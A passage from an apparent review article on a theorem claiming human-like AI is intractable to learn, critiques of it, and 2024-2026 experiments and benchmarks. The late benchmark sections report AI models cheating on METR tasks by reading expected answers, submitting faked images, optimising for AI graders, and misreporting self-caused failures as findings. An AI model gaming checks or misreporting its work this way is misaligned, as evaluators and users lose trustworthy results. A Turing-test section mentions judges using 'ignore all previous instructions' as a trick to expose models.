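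Guerzhoy illustrates the problem by replacing human behaviour with ImageNet, a large collection of photographs labelled by subject. The proof uses no facts about people, so it would work equally well if the situations were photographs and the behaviours were their labels. It would then show that learning to label ImageNet is intractable, although neural networks have done it successfully since 2012. Guerzhoy concludes that either the formal problem doesn't capture what people mean by "intractable", or the proof is flawed, or engineers managed an intractable task. To rule out the third option, he adds a task that is certainly easy, which is to learn whether a picture's average brightness is above or below 128 on a scale from 0 to 255. A program that assumes the answer depends on a brightness threshold has only about 256 thresholds to try, yet by the same proof this task would be intractable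 too.

The low target in AI-by-Learning supports the same conclusion. Suppose the situations are typed conversations and the behaviours are all strings of up to a hundred characters. Nearly all such strings are gibberish, so the chance of picking an acceptable reply at random is close to zero. A one-line program that always answers "Sorry, what do you mean?" would give an acceptable reply in perhaps one conversation in twenty, which is far better than chance, and Ingenia could write that program without any data. The target is therefore easy to reach when D is human conversation, and hard only for distributions without such shortcuts, like the ones in the puzzle.

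Guerzhoy also rejects the claim that the theorem sets a minimum difficulty for the real task. Van Rooij and colleagues made Ingenia's task easier in many ways but harder in one, because the method has to work for every distribution that a computer can sample efficiently, while real engineers need a method that works for only one distribution.

### What a repaired proof would need

Guerzhoy thinks that someone could try to prove the original claim, but he describes three obstacles. The first is that a proof about human behaviour needs a mathematical definition of it, and the complexity argument began from the lack of one. The second is that human behaviour is highly structured, which is his reply to anyone who would defend the claim by saying that behaviour is varied enough to be close to arbitrary. For example, photographs of situations contain the regular patterns of natural images, and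 chess moves obey the rules of chess. The third concerns the proof's restriction to distributions that a computer can sample efficiently, which Van Rooij has treated as significant. That restriction still admits vast numbers of distributions that no group of people would ever produce, such as one in which everyone answers every question with the output of a cryptographic hash function.

The second obstacle concerns a possible way around the first. People can follow step-by-step instructions, so perhaps some of their behaviour consists of running programs that nobody could learn from examples. For example, someone can encrypt a message with a one-time pad, a secret list of random numbers, by shifting the first letter along the alphabet by the first number, the second letter by the second number, and so on. To anyone who sees only the encrypted messages, each letter is equally likely to be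 any of the 26, so they have no better than a 1 in 26 chance of predicting it.

No machine can learn to predict this human behaviour, but other people can't either, and Guerzhoy says the failure isn't interesting. Anyone repairing the proof would have to find unlearnable behaviour that matters. People also have small working memories and usually need pen and paper for a long calculation. If the training data include their written steps, the calculation may become much easier to learn. If the data include computer code for the same procedure, there may be little left to learn.

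The third obstacle is inductive bias. The theorem shows that no method works for all distributions, but Guerzhoy notes that a good model exists for any particular function that a computer can calculate. Van Rooij and colleagues assume that a program for human behaviour exists, and they allow Ingenia to use any method. One such method ignores the data and prints that program. It is extremely fast and works when D is human behaviour, so on their own assumptions a tractable method for that D exists.

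Engineers can't use that method, because they would have to know the answer before starting. A child is a less artificial example, since children learn to behave like people from a few years of experience. If cognition is computation, as van Rooij and colleagues grant, a child's brain is a practical learning method with a suitable inductive bias built in. It is not yet known whether engineers can find a suitable bias of their own, and a theorem about all possible distributions doesn't settle that.

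AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes into which proteins fold, succeeded because it only had to handle a narrow class of problems. Predicting these shapes is NP-hard in the standard simplified models. But according to *A critique of Yudkowsky's protein folding heuristic*, a post on the forum LessWrong, natural proteins belong to a small and highly structured set, with a few thousand families of shapes, and look almost nothing like the worst cases in hardness proofs. AlphaFold learned from known structures within that set. According to the post, its success doesn't show that protein folding in general was ever solvable. Human behaviour may or may not have a similarly helpful structure.

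Some recent theory does address particular distributions. Hirahara and Nanashima use "prequential compression" to describe which distributions of sequences an efficient method can learn to predict. This means shortening a sequence item by item, using only what the earlier items have revealed. Applying this to human behaviour would mean measuring how far an efficient program can compress a record of what people do.

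Guerzhoy doesn't claim that human behaviour is learnable. He accepts that researchers may never find the right inductive biases, and he agrees with van Rooij and colleagues that there is no proof that AGI is inevitable.

### The restatement for psychologists

Guerzhoy first published his critique in 2024. His 2026 paper lists a version of it as published that year in *Computational Brain & Behavior*, which also published the theorem. That version's title has "intractable" in place of "impossible". Van Rooij and colleagues do not seem to have published a reply.

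Van Rooij and Guest have since repeated the result for a wider audience in *Combining Psychology With Artificial Intelligence*, published in *Current Directions in Psychological Science* in June 2026. The article presents the theorem as established, does not address Guerzhoy's objection, and illustrates the theorem with the claim that the sun will die out before anyone creates AGI through machine learning. At a billion steps a second, a computer could complete about 2^87 steps in the sun's remaining five billion years or so, so a method that needed 2^n steps would run out of time at n = 88. But the theorem doesn't establish that learning human behaviour takes 2^n steps, so it doesn't support the claim about the sun.

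Much of the article's advice doesn't depend on the theorem. Van Rooij and Guest warn psychologists against using AI systems in place of human participants, and against treating a successful prediction as an explanation. People could predict the tides from tables long before anyone explained them by the moon's gravity. A machine that predicted human behaviour perfectly could leave psychologists in the same position, so the second warning would hold even if AI-by-Learning were easy. They also argue that nobody can automate creating psychological theories. In a Radboud University announcement, van Rooij says that "good science is slow", while researchers face pressure to write as many papers as possible.

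### A taxonomy of doubts about language models

Guerzhoy's 2026 paper sorts arguments against language models by the kind of limit they claim. He distinguishes five:

1. No computer program can produce language at a human level. Penrose's argument from Gödel's theorems, which concern the limits of formal proof, belongs here.
2. Such a program exists but would take far too long to run. Guerzhoy places Fodor's version of the frame problem here, as a claim that this *may* be so.
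3. Such a program exists and runs quickly, but a language model can't learn it from a feasible amount of data.
4. Language models can't represent such a program at all. Critics who compare them to n-gram models, which predict the next word from a fixed number of preceding words, make this kind of claim. An n-gram model can't add two numbers of any length.
5. Producing human-level language isn't a computational process, so it is a mistake even to ask whether a language model could do it.

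Guerzhoy calls van Rooij and colleagues' argument a paradigm of the third kind, and finds that surprisingly many other arguments are of that kind too. For example, the linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller predicted in 2020 that no model trained purely on text would be able to complete "Three plus five equals" correctly. GPT-2 couldn't, but its successor GPT-3 could. A new model can therefore refute a claim about what models can learn, but not a claim about what is computable.

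The third category fits the Ingenia Theorem only roughly, because the category refers to the amount of data and the theorem is about computing time. Van Rooij and colleagues also say that Ingenia would need an astronomical number of samples, but their proof doesn't show this. Suppose that a perfect program K bits long exists. There are fewer than 2^(K+1) programs of that length or shorter. A program that is wrong at least 1 per cent of the time has at most a 0.99^m chance of getting m random examples right. With 70 examples for each bit of K, or 70 million if K is a million, almost certainly no program that inaccurate gets them all right. Searching through all the programs to find one that fits the examples may still take astronomically long.

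Guerzhoy also offers an argument from evolution against claims of intractability. If the physical world can't efficiently produce creatures that use language, then their appearance on Earth was exponentially unlikely. He suggests that anyone who finds that hard to believe should doubt P ≠ NP instead, as a minority of computer scientists already do. But it follows from his own critique that one can accept P ≠ NP and still believe that evolution had a reasonable chance of success. Evolution had to produce creatures that could cope with one world, and NP-hardness doesn't imply that any single case is hard. The argument still challenges van Rooij and colleagues, because the methods they permit aren't limited to machine learning and would include simulated evolution.

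### From human-like to human-level

Van Rooij and colleagues apply their theorem to both human-level and human-like AI, but B_s contains what a human might do in a situation, which may differ from what would work. A machine that instantly multiplies two ten-digit numbers outperforms people at the task, but no human could behave like that.

The difference matters less at the very low target that the theorem uses, because a machine that is good at a task will often do what a capable person would do. Stockfish was built to win at chess, but it matched people's moves about a third of the time or more in McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg's tests. A typical position allows about 30 legal moves, so a random choice would match about 3 per cent of the time. If nobody could build a machine that beat chance at acting like people, it would be hard to see how anyone could build one that did most of their tasks.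 A proof that really covered human behaviour would therefore also cast doubt on whether AI could meet the task standard. But Stockfish also shows that, in chess at least, a program can beat the theorem's target without imitating human games. Chess is far simpler than most human tasks, but the formal problem contains no condition that excludes it.

The difference between the two standards matters much more for the claim about decoys. A system that makes mistakes no person would make is a poor substitute for a participant in a psychology experiment. An employer applying Nilsson's test would care how often the system was wrong and how much damage its mistakes did, but not whether they were typical of people, so a strict test can show that a system is unlike a person without showing that it is worse at the job.

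Someone could rewrite the theorem for tasks by letting B_s contain the actions that complete the task. The same proof would work, since it doesn't depend on the behaviours being human. It would show that no fast method can learn every possible task from examples, which people can't do either.

The task standard also lets engineers use information that Ingenia doesn't have. In the formal problem, Ingenia gets only samples, but someone building a machine to do a task can often let it try something and see whether it worked, which can make a hard problem easy. Imagine a lamp connected to some unknown subset of 1,000 switches. It lights up when an odd number of the connected switches are on, except that one reading in ten is wrong. If you only see readings for random settings of the switches, there is no known fast way to work out which ones are connected, and some cryptographic systems rely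 on this difficulty. If you can set the switches yourself, you can turn on one at a time, take 25 readings for each, and almost certainly identify all the connected switches after 25,000 readings.

Many tasks allow this kind of experiment. For example, a machine can run a program against tests or a proof through a proof checker. Comforting a friend has no such test, so a machine that learns to do it still depends on people's reactions or on records of what people have said.

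## Experiments on how human-like machine behaviour is, 2024 to 2026

Van Rooij and colleagues infer from their theorem that the AI systems that engineers can build in practice cannot capture human behaviour even approximately. Researchers can check this by comparing a system's behaviour with people's, and since 2024 they have run several large comparisons, all using the human-like standard.

### Five minutes with a stranger

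In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, Jones and Bergen (2025) analysed 1,023 games in which a judge chatted with a person and a machine at the same time. The players were 126 psychology undergraduates and 158 people from Prolific, a website that recruits paid study participants. Each game lasted up to five minutes and typically had eight messages.

Some of the language models got only a short prompt with instructions to convince the judge that they were human, the rules, and some recent news. Others also got a persona, an introverted young person who knows internet culture and uses slang. Jones and Bergen chose this persona after trying five prompts and seven models. They also entered ELIZA, a 1960s chatbot that follows hand-written rules, to check that judges could spot a weak imitation. The table shows how often judges picked the machine as the human.

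| System | Undergraduates | Prolific | All games |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 69% | 76% | 73% |
| Llama 3.1 with persona | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| Llama 3.1, short prompt | 26% | 47% | 38% |
| GPT-4.5, short prompt | 28% | 42% | 36% |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 23% |
| GPT-4o, short prompt | 17% | 25% | 21% |

To fulfil Turing's forecast, a machine has to fool the judge in at least 30 per cent of games. GPT-4.5 and Llama 3.1 both did so overall, even without the persona. But ELIZA came close with the Prolific judges, so the threshold is low.

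Judges picked GPT-4.5 as the human in 73 per cent of games. They would have picked a perfect imitation of a person half the time, because they would have had no way to tell the two apart. GPT-4.5's messages must therefore have differed from people's in some way that the judges noticed and misread. Reversing the judges' verdicts would have identified the machine in 73 per cent of games. GPT-4.5 deceived the judges by fitting their idea of a person better than the people did, which means it fell slightly short of behaving as people do.

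In an earlier public version of the test, which Jones and Bergen ran online and reported in *Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?* (2023), people passed as human in only 66 per cent of games, compared with 49.7 per cent for GPT-4 with its best prompt.

Judges in the 2025 study made small talk in 61 per cent of games and asked questions to test knowledge or reasoning in only 12 per cent. They did best when they said something bizarre or tried a trick such as "ignore all previous instructions", but few did. They were also right more often than usual when they picked a witness as the human because it lacked some piece of knowledge. A modern language model has to avoid displaying much of its knowledge to pass, just as Turing expected his machine to make deliberate mistakes in arithmetic.

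In a conversation of this kind, the judge and the witness have no shared past and will never meet again, so the judge can't find out whether the witness keeps a promise, holds a grudge or remembers the conversation next week. *Book your room in the Turing Hotel!* (2026) argues that the classical test covers only a narrow slice of natural conversation, and proposes a version with several people and several AIs. The judges may also be a weak point. *Inverse Turing Bench* (2026) reuses 557 pairs of Jones and Bergen's conversations to test whether language models can tell the human from the machine.

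### Ten minutes with a friend

A friend is harder to fool than a stranger. In *Who are you?*, Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues (2026) extended the game to ten minutes and asked the machine to pass for a particular person, one of the paper's authors. Their system combined a language model with a tool that searched ten years of the author's private messages. Twenty of the author's friends and colleagues took part, and the judges came from this group.

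In 20 rounds, the judge chatted with both the author and the system, and picked the author 13 times. In another ten rounds, the system and a friend of the author both tried to impersonate the author, and the judge picked the system seven times. If the judge had chosen by coin toss, results at least as lopsided would occur about 26 per cent of the time in the first set of rounds and about 34 per cent in the second.

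The study had too few rounds to show that friends can't tell the difference. Judges would have had to pick the author in at least 15 of the 20 rounds before the usual statistical test ruled out guessing, so the study could only have detected a large effect. The game also gives the players a set topic, such as how to rescue a baby elephant from the roof of a skyscraper. This stops a judge from asking what a suspicious friend would ask, like "What did I give you for your birthday last year?"

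Wellyanto and colleagues also describe a study called the Individual Turing Test, in which acquaintances of a volunteer ranked possible replies by how likely the volunteer was to have written them. The imitations failed with these judges but did far better with strangers. How human-like a system seems therefore depends partly on how well the judge knows the person it is imitating.

### Ten million choices

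Psychology experiments are easier to score than conversations because researchers can check whether a model predicted which button a participant pressed. *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, *Nature*, 2025) introduced Centaur, a model that predicts these choices.

The training data, Psych-101, cover 160 experiments in which 60,092 people made 10,681,650 choices. In one experiment, people chose repeatedly between two slot machines and saw what each choice won. In others they picked between lotteries, forecast the weather from tarot cards, or said which of three objects was the odd one out. Binz and colleagues rewrote each person's session as plain English text, including the instructions, what the person saw, which button they pressed and what happened next.

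Binz and colleagues built Centaur from Llama 3.1 70B, a Meta language model with 70 billion parameters. They left those parameters unchanged and added new ones equal to 0.15 per cent of the total. They trained the new parameters only to predict the buttons people pressed, not the text of the instructions. Training took about five days on one graphics chip. They used data from 90 per cent of the participants for training and tested Centaur on the rest.

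Their measure of error, the negative log-likelihood, works like this. Before each choice, the model gives every option a probability. If it gave probability p to the option the person chose, its error is −ln p. A model that gave the chosen button 80 per cent has an error of 0.22, and one that gave it 20 per cent has an error of 1.61. Guessing evenly between two buttons gives 0.69. The average errors were:

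- Centaur: 0.44, the same as giving each actual choice a probability of about 64 per cent.
- Llama without the extra training: 0.58, or about 56 per cent.
- Specialised models that psychologists had built for each type of experiment: 0.56, or about 57 per cent.

Centaur beat the specialised models in all but one experiment. The improvement was consistent but modest, and on average Centaur's predictions of what a person would do next were still quite uncertain.

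In these tests, Centaur was given everything the person had done so far. Binz and colleagues also ran it with its own earlier choices as input instead of a person's. On one slot-machine task it scored an average of 54.1 points, against 52.8 for people, and explored the unfamiliar machine about as much as they did. On another task, some people repeat whatever was rewarded last time while others work out how the game is structured, and Centaur's simulated players included both types and mixtures of them.

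### New stories, new games

Binz and colleagues tested the model on experiments that weren't in Psych-101, because a large enough lookup table could do well on the ones that were.

The researchers first changed the story of a task in the training data, replacing spaceships that visit planets to look for treasure with magic carpets but keeping the same structure. Centaur's error was 0.51, against 0.63 for Llama and 0.61 for a specialised model. Next they tried a game with three options, where guessing evenly gives an error of about 1.10. Psych-101 included games with two options and with more than three, but none with exactly three. Centaur's error was 0.42, against 0.62 for Llama and 0.98 for the specialised model. Finally they used questions based on the American law school admission test, having kept all studies of logical reasoning out of the training data. Centaur's error was 1.65 and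 Llama's was 1.92, with no specialised model to compare. Centaur also did well on six more types of experiment, including moral dilemmas and economic games.

These generalisations are real but fairly small, because the game is the same whether its story involves magic carpets or spaceships, and Llama had already been trained on a vast amount of human writing before it was given any experiments.

For one experiment, Binz and colleagues found a one-sentence rule that predicts people's choices as well as Centaur, which has 70 billion parameters. People in the experiment chose between two products after seeing whether each of four experts, of different reliability, had rated it positively. Binz and colleagues asked another language model, DeepSeek-R1, to describe how people chose. It suggested that people pick the product with more positive ratings and break ties by following the most reliable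 expert. This rule predicted choices much less well than Centaur did. The choices that only Centaur had predicted showed that people sometimes sided with a reliable expert against the majority. The researchers changed the rule to a weighted mixture of the number of positive ratings and the experts' reliability, which made it as accurate as Centaur. Nobody has shown that behaviour in the other experiments, let alone in everyday life, can be specified so briefly.

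### Taking the instructions away

If Centaur understands an experiment, it should do badly when nobody tells it what the experiment is. Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, tested this on the four tasks where Centaur had predicted people best. In one, people decide whether to plant trees with various amounts of leaves and branches, and learn which kinds grow well in each of two gardens. Liu and Ding changed the text in three ways:

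- They deleted the instructions but kept the record of what the person saw, did and won.
- They replaced the instructions with an order always to answer J.
- They deleted everything except the sequence of buttons the person had pressed.

Centaur did worse each time, so it had been using the removed information. But with the instructions missing or replaced, it still beat the specialised models on all four tasks. When given only the sequence of buttons, it beat them on two. Liu and Ding conclude that Centaur doesn't truly understand the instructions and relies on superficial statistical patterns. They cite an earlier test by Xie and Zhu, who removed only the crucial parts of the instructions and found that Centaur still did much better than the specialised models.

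The version with only the buttons is the most damaging. A person who has pressed J nine times in a row will probably press it again, and a model can use that habit to predict the next press without any information about the trees. Some of Centaur's advantage over the psychologists' models may come from habits like this, which are real facts about human behaviour but have little to do with the thinking that the experiments were meant to study.

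The other two versions are weaker evidence. With the instructions removed, the record still included feedback such as "You would have gotten 50 points, had you accepted to plant the tree", from which most readers could work out the game. In the other version, the order to answer J appeared above the record of a person who had never received it and kept pressing both buttons. Liu and Ding reason that a model that followed the order would always answer J, but Centaur is meant to predict the person's next choice, and that person was clearly not following the order.

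### A memory for 256 digits

Jeffrey Bowers, a cognitive scientist at the University of Bristol, tested whether Centaur has human limits. *Researchers claim their AI model simulates the human mind*, a news story for *Science* (O'Grady, 2025), reported that it could recall up to 256 digits, while people commonly manage about seven. Bowers could also prompt it to give reaction times of one millisecond. A University of Edinburgh lecture on criticisms of Centaur gives a lower figure, perfect recall of lists of up to 64 items, and adds that the model either kept a whole list or lost all of it. People usually lose a few items and keep the rest.

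Psych-101 includes memory-span experiments, and Centaur predicted people's answers in those better than psychologists' specialised models did. It had learned how people perform on lists of the lengths in its training data, but not that human memory has a limit. Its design doesn't impose one, because a language model can access every digit in the text. The specialised models predict less accurately, but if a psychologist builds a memory limit into one, that limit will still apply to a list of 256 digits.

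Bowers and his colleagues make their wider case in *Centaur: A model without a theory*. They value Psych-101 as a resource, but say that Binz and colleagues never put Centaur through severe tests, and that a model can predict behaviour without explaining it. *Not Even Wrong* (2025) similarly calls Centaur a step towards a unified model of behaviour without cognition, and adds that the same method would probably fit any data with some statistical regularity. These are good reasons for a psychologist to be disappointed, but a unified model of behaviour would refute the complexity argument even if it didn't model cognition.

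Binz and colleagues don't seem to have published a reply to any of these critics. Live Science asked them about Liu and Ding's study but had received no response by publication. In their original paper, they do concede that Centaur still has to be turned into a theory of the mind, and that Psych-101 leans towards learning and decision-making, has too many Western participants and leaves out whatever can't be put into words.

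### Simulating particular people

Centaur learns about a person only from their earlier choices in the same experiment. In *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) gave a language model much more information about each person. An AI interviewer talked to each of 1,052 American adults for about two hours about their lives and opinions. The participants then filled in questionnaires, played economic games for real money and took part in five experiments. The language model read one person's interview at a time and answered as that person.

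The first version of the study, from November 2024, became known for its figure of 85 per cent. Participants answered the same questions again two weeks later, and the simulations were 85 per cent as accurate as the participants themselves at matching the first answers. *Identity from the Outside* (2026) points out that this doesn't mean the simulations gave the right answer 85 per cent of the time. Simulations given only basic facts such as age, sex and race reached about 70 per cent on the same scale.

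A 2026 revision, which uses a newer model (Claude Opus 5.5), gives the raw figures for 150 questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes:

| Method | Answers matched |
|---|---|
| Guessing at random | 35% |
| Always giving the sample's most common answer | 59.3% |
| Simulation from demographic facts | 60.4% |
| Simulation from the interview | 69.4% |
| Simulation from the interview and other survey answers | 72.8% |
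| A smaller model also trained on other participants' answers | 75.2% |
| The same person two weeks later | 79.5% |

Dividing by the retest figure makes the weaker methods look better than they are. Always giving the most common answer scores 75 per cent on that scale (59.3 divided by 79.5), even though it requires no knowledge of the person. A fairer measure is how far a simulation moves from that method's score towards the retest figure. Simulations based on the interview alone cover half the distance, and those based on the interview and survey together cover about two-thirds.

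Some of that comes from looking up answers in the interviews. Park and colleagues removed questions that overlapped with the interview, but estimate that the interviews still state the answer to about one question in ten and give grounds for inferring it in about four in ten. For example, someone who mentions being a full-time student probably has no workplace supervisor.

The interviews didn't improve predictions in the economic games, where people decided things like how much of a sum to share with a stranger. On a scale from 0 to 1, the simulations' choices differed from people's real choices by 0.27 to 0.29 on average, and the best-informed simulation was off by 0.29. Predicting the average choice for everyone gave an error of 0.28, while people differed from their own earlier choices by 0.21. The simulated people behaved too much like the self-interested players in economics textbooks,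 even when the simulations included people's life stories. The simulations also exaggerated the effects of the five experiments, typically about fivefold even with the fullest information.

Peng and colleagues (2025) reported a more discouraging result from a larger set of tests in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*. They used simulations that companies call digital twins, each built from a person's answers to more than 500 questions. Across 19 studies and 164 outcomes, the average correlation between the twins' responses and the real people's was 0.20, where 1 is perfect and 0 means no relationship. The twins were only modestly more accurate than the same language model with no information about the person.

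The gap between a correlation of 0.20 and an accuracy of 72.8 per cent arises partly because the two figures measure different things. If nine people in ten say yes to a question, a model that always says yes is 90 per cent accurate, even though it can't tell the tenth person from the others. Correlation measures only how well a model predicts the differences between people. The tests also differed, as Park and colleagues mostly predicted survey answers from interviews and other survey answers. Their results on the economic games suggest that what people do is harder to predict than what they say about themselves.

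### Why people don't match themselves

It is unreasonable to expect a machine to match a person's answers every time, because people don't always give the same answers when asked again. Some change their minds within two weeks, and others never had a firm opinion and picked whichever option felt right that day.

Suppose someone would say yes to a question on 90 per cent of days and no on the other 10 per cent. If you ask them twice, the chance of getting the same answer is

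0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82.

A perfect copy of this person would have the same habits, so it would also match a given answer 82 per cent of the time. The retest figure is therefore the right target for a machine meant to behave like the person. A machine that scored lower would be missing something, and one that scored much higher would be more consistent than the person.

A machine could in principle predict someone's survey answers better than they could reproduce them, so the retest figure, which people often call a ceiling, isn't quite one for prediction. If a person says yes to a question 90 per cent of the time, a program that always said yes would be right 90 per cent of the time. It would be more accurate than the person's own repeat answers, or a copy that wavers as the person does, because it leaves out the wavering. If every question in the survey had two possible answers and everyone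 were equally consistent, retest agreement of 79.5 per cent would put the limit for prediction at about 88 per cent.

### Do the results contradict the theorem?

The theorem covers only methods that work for every distribution, so no experiment on people can contradict it. Experiments can only test what van Rooij and colleagues concluded from it about real systems. A system only has to do slightly better than random choice to meet their formal target.

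One reading is that existing systems have met this target and the conclusion is wrong. A random string of letters would almost never pass for a chat message, but GPT-4.5's messages passed for a person's in most games. On the survey, random guessing matched 35 per cent of people's answers, and the best simulation that hadn't trained on those questions matched 72.8 per cent. Centaur is a less clear case because a person might choose either of two slot machines, so both choices are human-like by the theorem's definition and a random choice always succeeds. Binz and colleagues gave Centaur the harder task of predicting which machine a particular person would choose, and it did better than chance.

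The other reading is that these tests cover too few situations for success in them to be evidence about the rest of human behaviour. Federico Adolfi, one of van Rooij's co-authors on the theorem, called 160 experiments "a grain of sand in the infinite pool of cognition" (quoted by the technology blog ArnoldIT, 2025). In most of the experiments, people press one of a few buttons. Surveys have a fixed list of answers, and Jones and Bergen's conversations lasted five minutes.

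This fails as a defence of the claim about chance, because a program needs to beat chance by only a tiny margin. Suppose that only one in a million of the situations people meet resembles a psychology experiment. A program that beats chance by ten percentage points in those, and picks at random in all the others, beats chance overall by one in ten million. That margin is useless in practice, but if n binary digits describe a situation, a margin of 1/n³ would satisfy the theorem, which is one in a billion when n is 1,000.

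Adolfi's objection is much stronger against the claim that Centaur or any other system behaves like a person *in general*. Centaur's memory for digits and the failure of interviews to improve predictions in the economic games both fit van Rooij and colleagues' prediction that stricter tests would refute such claims. To support the general claim, researchers would have to sample situations from people's ordinary lives, including some that last for weeks or involve more than text. These studies instead used situations that researchers could type out and score.

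## Task results and forecasts, 2025 to 2026

Centaur's inhuman memory for digits would not count against it under the task standard. Between mid-2025 and late 2026, AI systems went from failing almost everything to solving almost everything on several difficult tests, without anyone having to specify all of human behaviour. They did much worse when tested on complete pieces of paid work.

### Games, mathematics and long tasks

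ARC-AGI-3, the latest version of Chollet's test, replaces the grid puzzles with small computer games. The player has to work out what the controls do and how to win by trying things, and the score depends on how many actions this takes compared with people. When the ARC Prize Foundation released the test in March 2026, people could solve every game and the best AI model scored 0.5 per cent. In September OpenAI's new model scored 99.9 per cent. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, quotes the foundation's Greg Kamradt as saying that the model played more efficiently than the human baseline on 96 per cent of levels.

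The score depends heavily on the harness, the software that connects the model to the game. The model scored 99.9 per cent with a harness that uses OpenAI's own features for managing its memory between steps, and 62.7 per cent with the foundation's standard harness. MindStudio, a company that sells AI tools, objects that OpenAI's launch chart compares the higher figure with scores that older models got under less favourable conditions. The lower figure is the fair one to compare with the 0.5 per cent from March, and the rise over six months is still very large.

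FrontierMath Tier 4 is a set of research-level mathematics problems whose answers a computer can check. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, launched it in July 2025, when the best score was about 5 per cent. GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 per cent, according to Latent Space, a newsletter for AI engineers.

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, measures the length of task that a model can complete with a 50% success rate. A task's length is the time skilled people take to do it, and most of the tasks are in software. This measure, called the model's time horizon, was about four minutes for GPT-4 and three and a half hours for GPT-5. For Claude Mythos Preview, which METR evaluated in early 2026, it was at least 16 hours. METR considers longer estimates unreliable because its tasks are too short to measure them.

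A computer can usually check whether a model has succeeded on these tests, just as it can detect checkmate in chess, so developers can train a model by letting it try different approaches and rewarding those that work.

### Work that a client would accept

The Remote Labor Index uses 240 real projects by freelancers from the website Upwork, in fields such as architecture, animation and audio production. The median project took the freelancer 11.5 hours. Human reviewers compare an AI system's work with the freelancer's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's version. When the index came out in October 2025, the best system produced acceptable work for 2.5 per cent of the projects. By July 2026 Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had reached 16.1 per cent, as the Chinese technology outlet 新智元 reported in *AI打工大排行* (2026).

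Some of that rise came from the set-up. A second AI agent, playing a demanding client, checked the work and sent it back for changes. Fable 5 could spend up to $150 on each project, against $50 for the other models in that round. The best of those models scored 8.3 per cent. US export controls interrupted the evaluation after 218 projects. If Fable 5 had failed all the remaining 22, its score would have been 14.6 per cent. So the index had risen at least fivefold in about eight months, but the best system still failed on more than four projects in five.

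Epoch ran a similar test on 11 tasks from its own staff's work, such as designing graphics and planning research. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65 per cent of the criteria for an employee's work. The models did better at coding and data analysis than at open-ended tasks. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the output limit so low that 22 per cent of the runs couldn't return an answer, then reported these failures as an important finding about the models it was testing.

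Despite the score of 65 per cent, Epoch would have rejected or revised the work on every one of these tasks if an employee had submitted it. A model can meet most of the criteria and still produce little work that is ready to use. Suppose a task has 20 criteria, and a model meets each one 95 per cent of the time, independently of the others. It meets all 20 only 36 per cent of the time (0.95^20). If it improves to 99 per cent on each criterion, it meets all 20 about 82 per cent of the time. A small improvement on each criterion can therefore greatly increase the share of work that is ready to use.

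In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) repeated the test in November with newer models, and again none met Epoch's standard for employees. But the choice of tasks makes this result look slightly worse than it is. Epoch had removed a simple chart-making task from the October test because Fable 5.1 could usually do it acceptably on the first attempt, and Epoch now partly automates that work. If testers keep dropping the tasks that machines have mastered, machines will always fail the tasks that remain.

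### Success has to be specified too

Defining success is a much smaller job than describing how people behave, but experts still often get it wrong. SWE-bench Verified, for years a standard test of programming ability, has 500 problems taken from real software projects. In each, a model tries to repair a reported fault, and the project's own tests are run on the repair. In February 2026 OpenAI announced that it would stop reporting SWE-bench Verified scores. Its staff had examined the 138 problems that a strong model often failed and found serious flaws in at least 59.4 per cent of them. Some tests rejected repairs that worked. For example, a test might require a new function to have a name that the fault report never mentions.

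OpenAI chose the 138 problems because a model struggled with them, so 59.4 per cent isn't the error rate for the whole set. It amounts to about 82 problems, or 16 per cent of the 500. These errors make programs look worse than they are. Landgrebe and Smith report that the audit also found a problem that inflates scores. Models from several developers could reproduce some of the reference solutions, a strong sign that the models had seen those solutions in training.

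Epoch published a corrected version of FrontierMath in June 2026. The update addressed errors in 42 per cent of the problems and reduced Tier 4 from 50 problems to 43, even though specialists wrote the problems and mathematics has the clearest standard of success of any subject. Epoch also reviews other organisations' benchmarks. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that in one round it rated one benchmark as verified and three as flawed, and couldn't reach a verdict on four others because too little information had been published.

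A task's author also has to decide which ways of succeeding are allowed. In June 2026 METR estimated the time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol, another OpenAI model, which had cheated on some of the tasks. Cheating here means getting the score without doing the work, for instance by finding the expected answers in a file. Counting those attempts as failures gave an estimate of 11.3 hours, while counting them as successes gave over 270 hours. METR considered neither figure robust.

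The range can be this wide because METR fits a curve to the results and defines the time horizon as the task length at which success falls to 50 per cent. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the odds of success halve whenever tasks become four times as long. If a model succeeds at 80 of 100 tasks that take 16 hours, its odds are 4 to 1. They fall to 2 to 1 at 64 hours and to even at 256 hours, so its time horizon is 256 hours. If 30 of those 80 successes involved cheating and are counted as failures instead, the odds are even at 16 hours, and the time horizon is 16 hours, a sixteenth of the earlier figure.

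An employee would usually know without being told that copying the answers doesn't count, but people who write tests for machines have to state this or catch the copying afterwards. Having another AI system judge the work doesn't solve this. Automated judges tried for the Remote Labor Index overrated GPT-5.5's success by almost three times. In one project, GPT-5.5 submitted faked pictures of a 3D model, and only someone who opened the model itself could have noticed. In *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz similarly complains that GPT-6.2 Astra is very good at producing what an AI grader will rate highly but poor at working out what the user wanted.

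A critic can revise the complexity argument to say that builders need a specification of success for every human task, rather than a specification of human behaviour, and that this may also be too much to ask. The audits partly support this argument, because even carefully written specifications contained many errors. But people found those errors and corrected or withdrew the tests, and the models became much better at programming and mathematics despite them, so a flawed specification can evidently still be good enough to train a useful system.

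### Tasks without an agreed standard

Some tasks may have no standard to write down. In *Why AGI is impossible*, the mathematician David Bachman argues that AI will never match people at tasks where professionals don't agree about what is good. He reasons that a model trained by reward quickly learns that 1 + 1 is 2 if that answer is always rewarded, but has a much harder time if half the rewards go to 2 and half to 3. He expects AI to do well at programming and medical diagnosis, because programs either work or don't and most doctors agree on most diagnoses. But he argues that critics of fine art have no common standard, so a model trained on their verdicts would learn to produce something average. He proposes defining AGI by only those tasks on which professionals agree.

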